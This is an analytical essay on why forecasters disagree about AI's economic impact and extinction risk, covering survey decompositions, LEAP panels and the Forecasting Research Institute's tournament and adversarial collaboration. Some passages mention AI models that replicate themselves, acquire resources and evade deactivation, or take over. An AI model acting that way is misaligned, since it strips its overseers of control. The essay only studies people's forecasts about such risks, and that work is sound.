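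Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do have many parts. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny. A good list of premises separates distinct uncertainties, and a hidden factor that drives several premises should become a premise itself. Carlsmith also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Soares agrees that some arguments have many necessary steps and others don't, but thinks survival is the outcome that requires many steps. Carlsmith partly conceded on the fifth premise and considered raising its probability, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control.

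The objection is a good reason to distrust the level of these forecasts, especially the low ones, but it does less to explain why people's forecasts differ. Moving from six premises to three raised Soares's answer by a factor of 1.1 and barely changed Carlsmith's, whereas changing the inputs on a fixed list changed the product by a factor of millions. The bias may still affect some people more than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who shared Soares's worry, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

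Carlsmith no longer holds the 5% estimate; a note added in May 2022 puts the risk above 10% without saying which premises changed. In October 2023, after reading the superforecasters' reviews, Carlsmith reported moving only somewhat towards them, because their written arguments had not been very persuasive and their record on long-term questions was less proven. Most of the public reviews predate ChatGPT, and their answers on timelines have probably aged worst. If everyone now put the first premise at 100% and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's forecast would fall from 13 to 6 times Garfinkel's but rise from 25 to 30 times the superforecasters' product.

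## Do forecasters disagree about the pace of AI or about its effects?

Carlsmith's first premise is about when powerful AI arrives, and the later ones are mostly about what follows. A similar division applies to economic forecasts. Someone who expects AI to add little to growth may doubt that it will become very capable soon, or think that even very capable AI would add little. Evidence about what AI can do would help answer the first doubt, but the second depends on how economies absorb new technology.

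In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). Cunningham thought that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and less over AI's economic impact so far, the speed of adoption, or how well AI services can replace human ones. Karger and colleagues designed part of their survey to test this and reached the opposite conclusion.

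### One survey, three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, although the organisers paid $100 an hour. Karger and colleagues weight the economists' answers by experience and continent to make them more representative of everyone invited.

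Respondents first forecast each economic outcome unconditionally, then forecast it under each of three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030. They also gave the probability that each scenario would best match what happens. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts of annual US GDP growth.

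| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance coding jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
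| Unconditional | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The economists thought significant progress likely, putting a 61.4% probability on the moderate and rapid scenarios together, but expected even rapid progress to raise growth only modestly. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, faster than they forecast for the rapid scenario. Their most common reason for expecting a modest effect was slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration.

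### Splitting a gap between two people

To explain their method, Karger and colleagues invent two forecasters, a new A and B. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their overall expectations are

A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.40%

B: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76%

The gap is 1.64 percentage points, and a method from demography can divide it between pace and effects. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa wanted to know why two populations had different death rates. One population might simply be older, or people of the same age might die at different rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula, which values each difference at the average of the two groups. Kitagawa designed it for rates, but the arithmetic works for any average. Here the scenarios take the place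 of age groups:

Pace: (0.4 − 0.1) × (7 − 2.2) = 1.44

Effects: 0.25 × (8 − 6) + 0.75 × (2 − 2.4) = 0.20

In the first line, 7 and 2.2 are the pair's average growth forecasts with and without rapid progress. In the second, 0.25 and 0.75 are their average probabilities of those two cases. Disagreement about pace accounts for 88% of the gap, so Cunningham would be right about this pair. If B adopted A's probability of rapid progress but kept its own growth forecasts for the two cases, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.84%, two-thirds of the way to A's.

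### Splitting the spread of a whole group

Kitagawa's formula compares two people at a time and does not account for how sure they are. The variance decomposition that Karger and colleagues use covers a whole group and includes each person's own uncertainty. It can be understood as drawing a growth rate at random in three steps. The first step is to draw a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. The second is to draw a forecaster, with a higher chance of selecting those who think the scenario likely. The third is to draw a growth rate from the range that this forecaster considers possible in that scenario. The variance of the results, which is the average squared distance from their mean, splits exactly into four parts.

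| Source of variance | Invented A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% |

The third and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. For A and B, disagreement about the scenario is more than three times as large as disagreement about growth within it. For the economists, disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about the scenario. Karger and colleagues find that disagreement within scenarios is larger for every outcome they decompose, among AI experts, superforecasters and the public as well as economists. They conclude that disagreement about AI's economic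 impact is mainly about the effects of a given level of capability.

Most of the variance, about 84%, comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, shown in the first two rows. The typical economist is much less sure about growth than the narrow range of medians suggests. For the rapid scenario, the median economist's own 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2% and 5.5%. AI forecasts in general are more evenly split. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within people and disagreement between them each made up about half of the variation across all the questions in the LEAP panel's early surveys. GDP forecasters start from a long and fairly steady record, which probably keeps their central estimates close together.

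The decomposition also gives more weight to disagreement about effects than Kitagawa's method does. A expects more growth than B under rapid progress but less otherwise. In Kitagawa's formula those differences partly cancel, as 0.50 − 0.30, because they partly cancel in the overall forecasts. In the variance they add up, because each is squared first. This is a reasonable way to measure how much people disagree about effects, but some of that disagreement doesn't affect their unconditional forecasts.

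### Could the economists' result have been different?

For the economists, the 0.3% is small partly for an arithmetical reason. Disagreement about which scenario will occur contributes

variance of people's probabilities × (mean growth if rapid − mean growth otherwise)²

to the total. The two means are those of the pooled forecasts, in which people who think a scenario likely count for more. For A and B, the probabilities lie 0.15 on either side of their average and the pooled means are 7.6% and 2.24%. The term is therefore 0.0225 × 5.36², or 0.65, out of a total variance of 6.05.

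The economists' published shares imply a gap of only about one percentage point between the pooled means. If A and B had kept their probabilities but used that gap, their scenario term would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.65. Because the formula squares the gap, people who think AI's pace matters little for growth will appear to agree about pace even when they strongly disagree about it.

The economists disagreed about whether AI progress would be rapid, with the middle half putting the chance between 6.7% and 20%. But if rapid progress adds one point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Even the most extreme disagreement possible, with 14% of the economists certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen, would have made little difference. With the same average probability and pooled means, disagreement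 about the scenario would have risen to 5.1% of the variance, less than a third of the disagreement about growth within scenarios. At the economists' actual probabilities, the two kinds of disagreement would be equal only if rapid progress added about seven points to growth.

The February 2026 round of LEAP provides a rough check, since it asked a different sample some of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but both samples had a median unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth to 2030. That is what we'd expect if ten more percentage points of probability add only a tenth of a point to forecast growth. Expectations may have risen further since. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in the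 summer of 2025 and again the following spring. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The 14% in the main survey may therefore be out of date, though a higher figure would barely change these growth forecasts unless economists also came to expect more growth from rapid progress.

So the decomposition is a weak test of whether economists agree about pace. The most informative result is their forecast of what would happen if AI surpassed people at most tasks. If Cunningham's claim means that economists would forecast an enormous boom once they assumed very capable AI, then their median forecast of 3.3%, or 3.5% twenty years later, is direct evidence against it. Pace explains little of the variance in their forecasts because they mostly agree that it isn't very important.

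### What ends up under "effects"

Forecasters can disagree within a scenario for reasons other than AI. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, so they combine the slow and moderate scenarios and infer the combined distribution from the other forecasts. This combined scenario accounts for about two-thirds of the within-scenario disagreement about growth to 2030.

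| Outcome | Disagreement within scenarios | Part in the slow or moderate case | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 19.4% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 11.6% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 39.7% | 32.2% | 0.2% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 13.8% | 9.8% | 0.5% |
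| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 19.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% |

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For 2050 it has by far the largest disagreement within scenarios, at 39.7% of the variance, but about four-fifths of that comes from scenarios without rapid AI progress. Economists would disagree about participation in 2050 even without AI, because they have different expectations about ageing, immigration and retirement. Similarly, an economist who is pessimistic about trade wars will forecast low growth in every scenario, and this will be counted in the decomposition as disagreement about the effects of AI.

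The combined case's share of the variance is so large mainly because the economists think that case is likely, which gives disagreement within it a weight of about 86%, against 14% for the rapid scenario. But before weighting, they disagree more about the effects of very capable AI than about an ordinary economy. Their expected growth rates to 2030 have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points if AI progress is rapid and 0.5 points if it isn't. Even after weighting, disagreement within the rapid scenario accounts for 5.6% of the variance in growth to 2030, many times the 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will occur.

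Combining the scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace. The middle half of the economists put the chance of slow progress between 16.8% and 60%, a much wider range than for rapid progress. When the slow and moderate scenarios are combined, differences in growth forecasts between people who expect slow progress and people who expect moderate progress count as disagreement about effects. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so a rough calculation puts this hidden disagreement at 1% or 2% of the total variance. That would be several times the reported 0.3%, but still far below 16.1%.

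The questions' dates also make it hard to separate pace from effects. The 2030 growth question covers 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. An economist could expect rapid AI to transform the economy from 2031 and still forecast ordinary growth for 2025 to 2029. The 2050 questions avoid this problem, but the scenarios don't specify AI's abilities after 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then may disagree about whether AI will surpass people in 2035 or never, and the decomposition will count this as disagreement about effects. Still, the dates can't be the main reason for the modest forecasts, since the median for 2045 to 2049 rises only to 3.5% under rapid progress.

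Karger and colleagues raise a related problem with their own scenarios. Each scenario combines research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine AI with different abilities. One may also expect AI to go far beyond the description while the other expects it to barely meet it. Either way, people given the same scenario can still disagree about AI itself. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents whose written explanations departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This gives some reassurance that respondents imagined a similar mix of abilities, but less that they agreed on how far AI would go beyond the description.

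The survey page displayed past growth prominently, which may have held the forecasts down. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to the past figures. If so, the scenario term would shrink especially sharply, since halving the gap between the pooled means cuts that term to a quarter. Karger and colleagues also cap growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, so that a few outliers don't dominate the variance. Some AI experts forecast growth well above that cap, and they are among the people for whom pace would matter most.

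Some answers had to be dropped because they implied a negative variance, which is impossible. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is likely and expects it to bring very different growth should give a wide range of overall outcomes. If the range is too narrow, the implied variance for the slow and moderate case can be negative. According to the paper's main text, 11% to 21% of economists' answers failed this check, depending on the question, but the appendix table gives 6% to 16%. For the public, the share reaches 42%. Dropping these answers probably understates the importance of scenarios somewhat, because people who think the scenario matters a great deal are more likely to fail the check.

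None of these problems is likely to change which of the two kinds of disagreement is larger in this sample, but together they make the published shares a poor measure of how much economists disagree about AI's effects themselves.

### What published forecasts can show

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) tabulates fourteen forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual economic growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. Twelve are at or below 2.8 points. The other two, GATE and a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that reaches 18%, both allow AI to take over nearly all human work within about twenty years. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years.

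The pattern fits Cunningham's claim, since the forecasts with the most capable AI have the most growth. But each row combines an assumption about AI with a view of the economy, and both change from row to row. The claim depends on what Acemoglu would forecast if AI could do everything, and we can't get that from his row.

In an invented example, a sceptic gives powerful AI a 10% chance and an optimist gives it 40%. Both expect 2% economic growth without it, and the optimist expects 20% with it. If the sceptic also expects 20%, the sceptic's overall forecast is 3.8% and the optimist's is 9.2%. The whole gap then comes from pace. If the sceptic expects only 3% with powerful AI, the sceptic's overall forecast falls to 2.1%, and Kitagawa's method attributes 60% of the gap to effects. A table of unconditional forecasts would list the sceptic's 3.8% or 2.1% without showing how much growth the sceptic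 expects if powerful AI arrives.

A closer comparison of a few entries counts against Cunningham's view. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to growth, assuming it is worth using for 30% of tasks (60% are exposed to AI, and using it is profitable for half of those). According to the same page, GATE can produce growth above 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. The two 30% figures aren't equivalent, because AI does the tasks outright in GATE but saves 40% of the labour cost in Aghion and Bunel's formula. Even so, a difference in growth that large at the same share of tasks must come mostly from the models' economic assumptions, especially about how much investment in AI leads to further growth.

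Some of the fourteen entries also build on earlier work, so they aren't all independent opinions. The International Monetary Fund took Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and labour savings, adapted his framework to Europe and spread the gain over five years instead of ten, which gave 0.2 points a year. The European Central Bank's estimate uses his framework as well. The Bank for International Settlements took its figure for AI's effect on productivity, 1.5 points a year, from earlier work that included a report by Goldman Sachs. Some entries measure total factor productivity, others labour productivity or GDP, and GATE covers the whole world. A model's output may also differ from what its maker believes. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

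Shenk looks at many of the same forecasts as Cunningham but finds three disagreements where Cunningham finds one. The first, about which tasks AI can do, is the one Cunningham identifies. The second is about how quickly institutions will let firms use AI. Goldman Sachs projects an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year and the OECD barely 0.5, and Shenk attributes the difference to regulation, liability and professional licensing. The third is about whether AI can automate research, which depends partly on AI and partly on how ideas turn into growth. Shenk and Cunningham can read nearly the same published numbers differently because those numbers don't include the conditional forecasts that would show which reading is right.

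Conditional forecasts from outside the survey suggest that the public dispute is about both pace and effects. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an Epoch researcher is 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would bring economic growth above 30% a year. The median economist in the survey gave only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI beats people at most tasks rather than all of them, and the remaining tasks could hold growth back. But they would have to hold it back a great deal to reconcile the two forecasts.

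Some of the economists may have read the rapid scenario and pictured a better version of present-day software. In the later draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Cunningham now answers that "things would go bananas". But the respondents had hours to think about the scenario and gave specific reasons, such as the time it takes to build power plants and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country. An optimist would have to answer those reasons with something other than faster progress on AI tests.

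### Does pace matter more for catastrophe?

Pace makes a much larger proportional difference to forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI under both slow and rapid progress by 2030. A global catastrophe here means one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

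| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The same experts expected rapid progress to raise reported cybercrime losses in 2031 by only about half, from $46 billion to $70 billion. The ratio for catastrophe is largest at the shortest horizon, as we'd expect if a slow start partly delays the danger. If progress is slow until 2030, there are still seventy years to build powerful AI before 2100.

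These are conditional forecasts, so the fivefold difference may reflect other things forecasters expect with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies, and not only the effect of faster progress. The experts still seem to attribute the extra risk to AI. The median expert thought AI would account for about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

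A fivefold difference is still small compared with the largest differences between people. In the 2023 debate, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%. Existential catastrophe is a narrower event than the one in LEAP's question, but the gap was also large on a question closer to LEAP's. The concerned group's median probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, compared with 1% for the skeptics.

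The LEAP medians give a rough upper limit on how much of such a gap disagreement about pace could explain. Suppose two people agree that the risk by 2100 is 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Even if one is certain of slow progress and the other of rapid, their forecasts differ only by a factor of five. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a third of the gap between 20% and 0.12%. If instead one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%, like the invented A and B, and both treat everything else as slow, their forecasts are 2.8% and 5.2%, which differ by less than a factor of two. The limit would be higher for people who see a much larger difference in risk between slow and rapid progress than the median expert does.

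Differences between group medians can be smaller. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 12% and the median superforecaster at 2.1%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* That gap is a factor of nearly six, about the same as the increase in LEAP's conditional risk from slow to rapid progress. Pace alone could explain it only if the superforecasters were almost certain of slow progress and the AI experts almost certain of rapid progress. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the median AI expert 15%. With LEAP's conditional risks, those probabilities would produce forecasts of 2.8% and 3.2%.

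The panelists' written explanations suggest that they disagreed about how societies respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. The median expert also thought it more likely than not that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panelists disagreed about what would follow, and some expected such events to serve as warnings that led to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

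## Why did weeks of debate barely move views on extinction risk?

Different expectations about the pace of AI can't produce a 170-fold gap in forecasts of catastrophe. Another possible explanation is that the two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested this twice, first in a large tournament and then in a small, intensive debate.

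### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments before giving their last forecasts. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons, which gave participants an incentive to share good arguments.

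| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI (including a fall in population below 5,000) | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much. The groups often agreed about AI in the near term and disagreed mainly about what would come later. Part of the disagreement wasn't specific to AI, since experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the difference was much larger for AI.

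Readers of the results suspected that the debate had been too shallow. Damien Laird, who took part, saw fewer comments and messages as the months went by. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

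### Eleven against eleven

FRI designed the 2023 study partly to answer these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle or explain their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The eleven skeptics came from the XPT, where each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%.

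The groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks in April and May. Every two weeks, each person had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

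| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed their change to the response of politicians and the public to AI risk, which had grown quickly after GPT-4's release that March. Their forecasts fell by a total of 38 percentage points, out of 55 for the whole group. One of the three was the median participant both before and after the debate, so the fall in the group's median from 25% to 20% is that person's reaction to the news.

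The debate changed a few minds slightly. After discussions on the forum, one concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% because they had come to think it more likely that AI could take over without killing everyone. A skeptic doubled a very low forecast after seeing that most people's forecasts were higher. Among the skeptics, five forecasts rose and four fell, not counting the correction of a typo.

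Academic adversarial collaborations don't reliably change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in them reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Unlike the 2023 forecasters, who had mostly old arguments, those scholars usually had new experiments to argue over.

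### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for why views barely moved. The first is that the participants were poorly chosen, didn't engage, or failed to understand each other. To check this, the researchers asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's case for its own view with the other group's version of that case.

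The two groups listed similar arguments for each side. Both said the skeptics argued that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably respond in time. Both said the concerned group argued that AI was progressing quickly, that alignment is a hard technical problem, and that competition makes developers careless. The groups also agreed that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented.

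A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case omitted the first argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This is the difference in framework described earlier, between multiplying the steps to extinction and multiplying the steps to survival. The skeptics may therefore have learned their opponents' arguments without taking in the calculation that connects them, although a concerned participant explained it to at least one skeptic on a recorded call.

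The study's executive summary calls the evidence against this first explanation moderate, while its conclusion calls it strong. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can list an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But ignorance of the arguments, which was the critics' main suspicion, can't explain much of a gap this size.

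### Measuring what an answer is worth

The second explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree on the risk once they assume that a particular event has happened. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Each participant estimated the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened, P(U given C). From these and the overall forecast, P(U), Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

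They then scored each question in two ways. The value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U given not C), P(U))

K(*q*, *p*) = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. It assumes a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. K is the improvement in score that someone who has moved from *p* to *q* expects from using *q* instead of *p*. The logarithms, which are to base 10, give a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than it would have in percentage points, which matters when half the participants' forecasts are near zero.

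The study's best-performing question works as an example. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the chance of that at 31.5%. Yael's forecast of catastrophe was 22.9%, which would become 30.5% after a "yes" and 19.4% after a "no". The value of information is therefore

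0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032

The largest possible value for Yael is 0.234, which would come from an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. The METR question is worth 1.35% of that.

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer two people should expect to be after learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues take the divergence in both directions and add the two. For a yes-or-no question, the sum simplifies to

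D(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* / odds of *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two people's forecasts, and the odds of *a* are *a*/(1 − *a*). Then

VOD = D now − [*r* × D if C + (1 − *r*) × D if not C]

Here *r* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. Its odds are the square root of the product of their odds. A positive VOD means that learning the answer should bring their views closer together, and a negative VOD means it should move them further apart.

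Yael's opposite number for this question was a skeptic with the alias Blake, whose forecast of catastrophe was 0.2%. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and would move to 0.22% after a "yes" and 0.196% after a "no". The compromise probability is 22.2%, so

VOD = 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) = 0.026

Resolving one of the study's top cruxes should close about 5% of the gap between Yael and Blake. They are the median pair on this measure among the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and the study's 5% figure comes from them. The study also gives the reduction as 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, but it gets that figure by applying the 5% to the gap between the two forecasts. Averaging the gaps after a "yes" and a "no" directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

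### What the cruxes showed

The table gives the median answers for six of the questions. "Risk" is the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the last column is the median across pairs.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
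| Two major powers formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% | 2.11% |
| Computing needed for a top result in one field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% | 1.43% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | 0.57% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% | −10.33% |

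The groups had different expectations for 2030, with the concerned group considering the METR finding 25 times as likely as the skeptics did. But this difference explains only a small part of their dispute about extinction risk. If the finding happens, the skeptics' median forecast rises tenfold to 1%, while the concerned group's is 25%.

The concerned group's 25% equals its starting forecast because its members' opposite reactions offset each other. Some would be more worried, because such abilities would mean that dangerous AI was close. Others would be less worried, because a successful test would show that testers can catch the problem in time. The median pair would move closer together mostly if METR finds nothing, because the concerned would then become slightly less worried.

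Faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests before AI systems are released, and a partisan split over AI are all popular topics, but none of them would change the median person's view of extinction risk in either group. Many participants thought 4% growth was quite possible without AI, so reaching it would be weak evidence about AI.

It is doubtful that these answers predict real changes of mind. Concerned participants expected to update little if governments adopted particular policies, yet political attention to AI was the main reason their forecasts fell during the study. Participants also revised their overall forecasts of catastrophe as they went along, so the same person's forecast can differ from one crux to the next in the published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*.

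### Why one question can't promise much

A consistent forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Yael's present forecast has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

If the average came out higher, Yael would already have a reason to raise the forecast. During the study, one skeptic saw about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic realised that the forecast must therefore already be too low and multiplied it by ten, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%.

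Under this rule, an honest and consistent skeptic must expect to stay a skeptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to ever raising it to 20%. Higher chances would push the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

Consistency restricts the concerned group much less. Someone at 20% can consistently expect an 80% chance of dropping almost to zero, as long as they also expect a 20% chance of becoming nearly certain of catastrophe. So consistency doesn't explain why the concerned group expected to move so little. If METR finds nothing by 2030, the group's median forecast would fall only from 25% to 22.8%, presumably because most of the danger they foresee could still come later.

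The same rule also shows what it takes for a crux to narrow a gap. Suppose Yael and Blake gave the METR finding the same probability. Yael's forecast would still average 22.9% and Blake's 0.2%, and since Yael's is higher whatever METR finds, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because the two disagree about how likely the finding is. Another pair, with the aliases Riley and Flint, disagree about that much more:

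| | Yael and Blake | Riley and Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding: concerned, skeptic | 31.5%, 15% | 55%, 1% |
| Compromise probability | 22% | 10% |
| Concerned participant's risk after "yes", "no" | 30.5%, 19.4% | 35%, 23.9% |
| Gap now | 22.7 points | 28.9 points |
| Expected gap after the answer | 21.7 points | 23.9 points |

Yael's and Riley's forecasts would each differ by about 11 points depending on whether the answer to the METR question was "yes" or "no". But the answer should narrow the gap between Riley and Flint by five points, and the gap between Yael and Blake by only one. On the logarithmic measure, it removes 23% of the disagreement between Riley and Flint. The 5% is a median across pairs that differ a great deal, and the METR question was the best crux for only 49 of the 121 pairs.

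Two forecasters can also expect new evidence to widen their disagreement. Riley gave a 20% chance that alignment researchers would halve their estimates, and would then drop from 30% to 15%. If they didn't, Riley would rise to about 34%. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, gave the event a 1% chance and wouldn't react to it. The compromise probability of the event is about 5%, much lower than Riley's 20%, so the pair should expect to end up about 33 points apart instead of 30. Riley and Claire each expect no change in their own forecast, so the predicted divergence comes entirely from mixing their probabilities.

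Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce their disagreement much, because if there were one they would already disagree less. This reasoning strictly holds only when both people assign the same probability to the question's answer. The study itself gives a hypothetical counterexample, in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether the boom happens would remove 99% of their disagreement.

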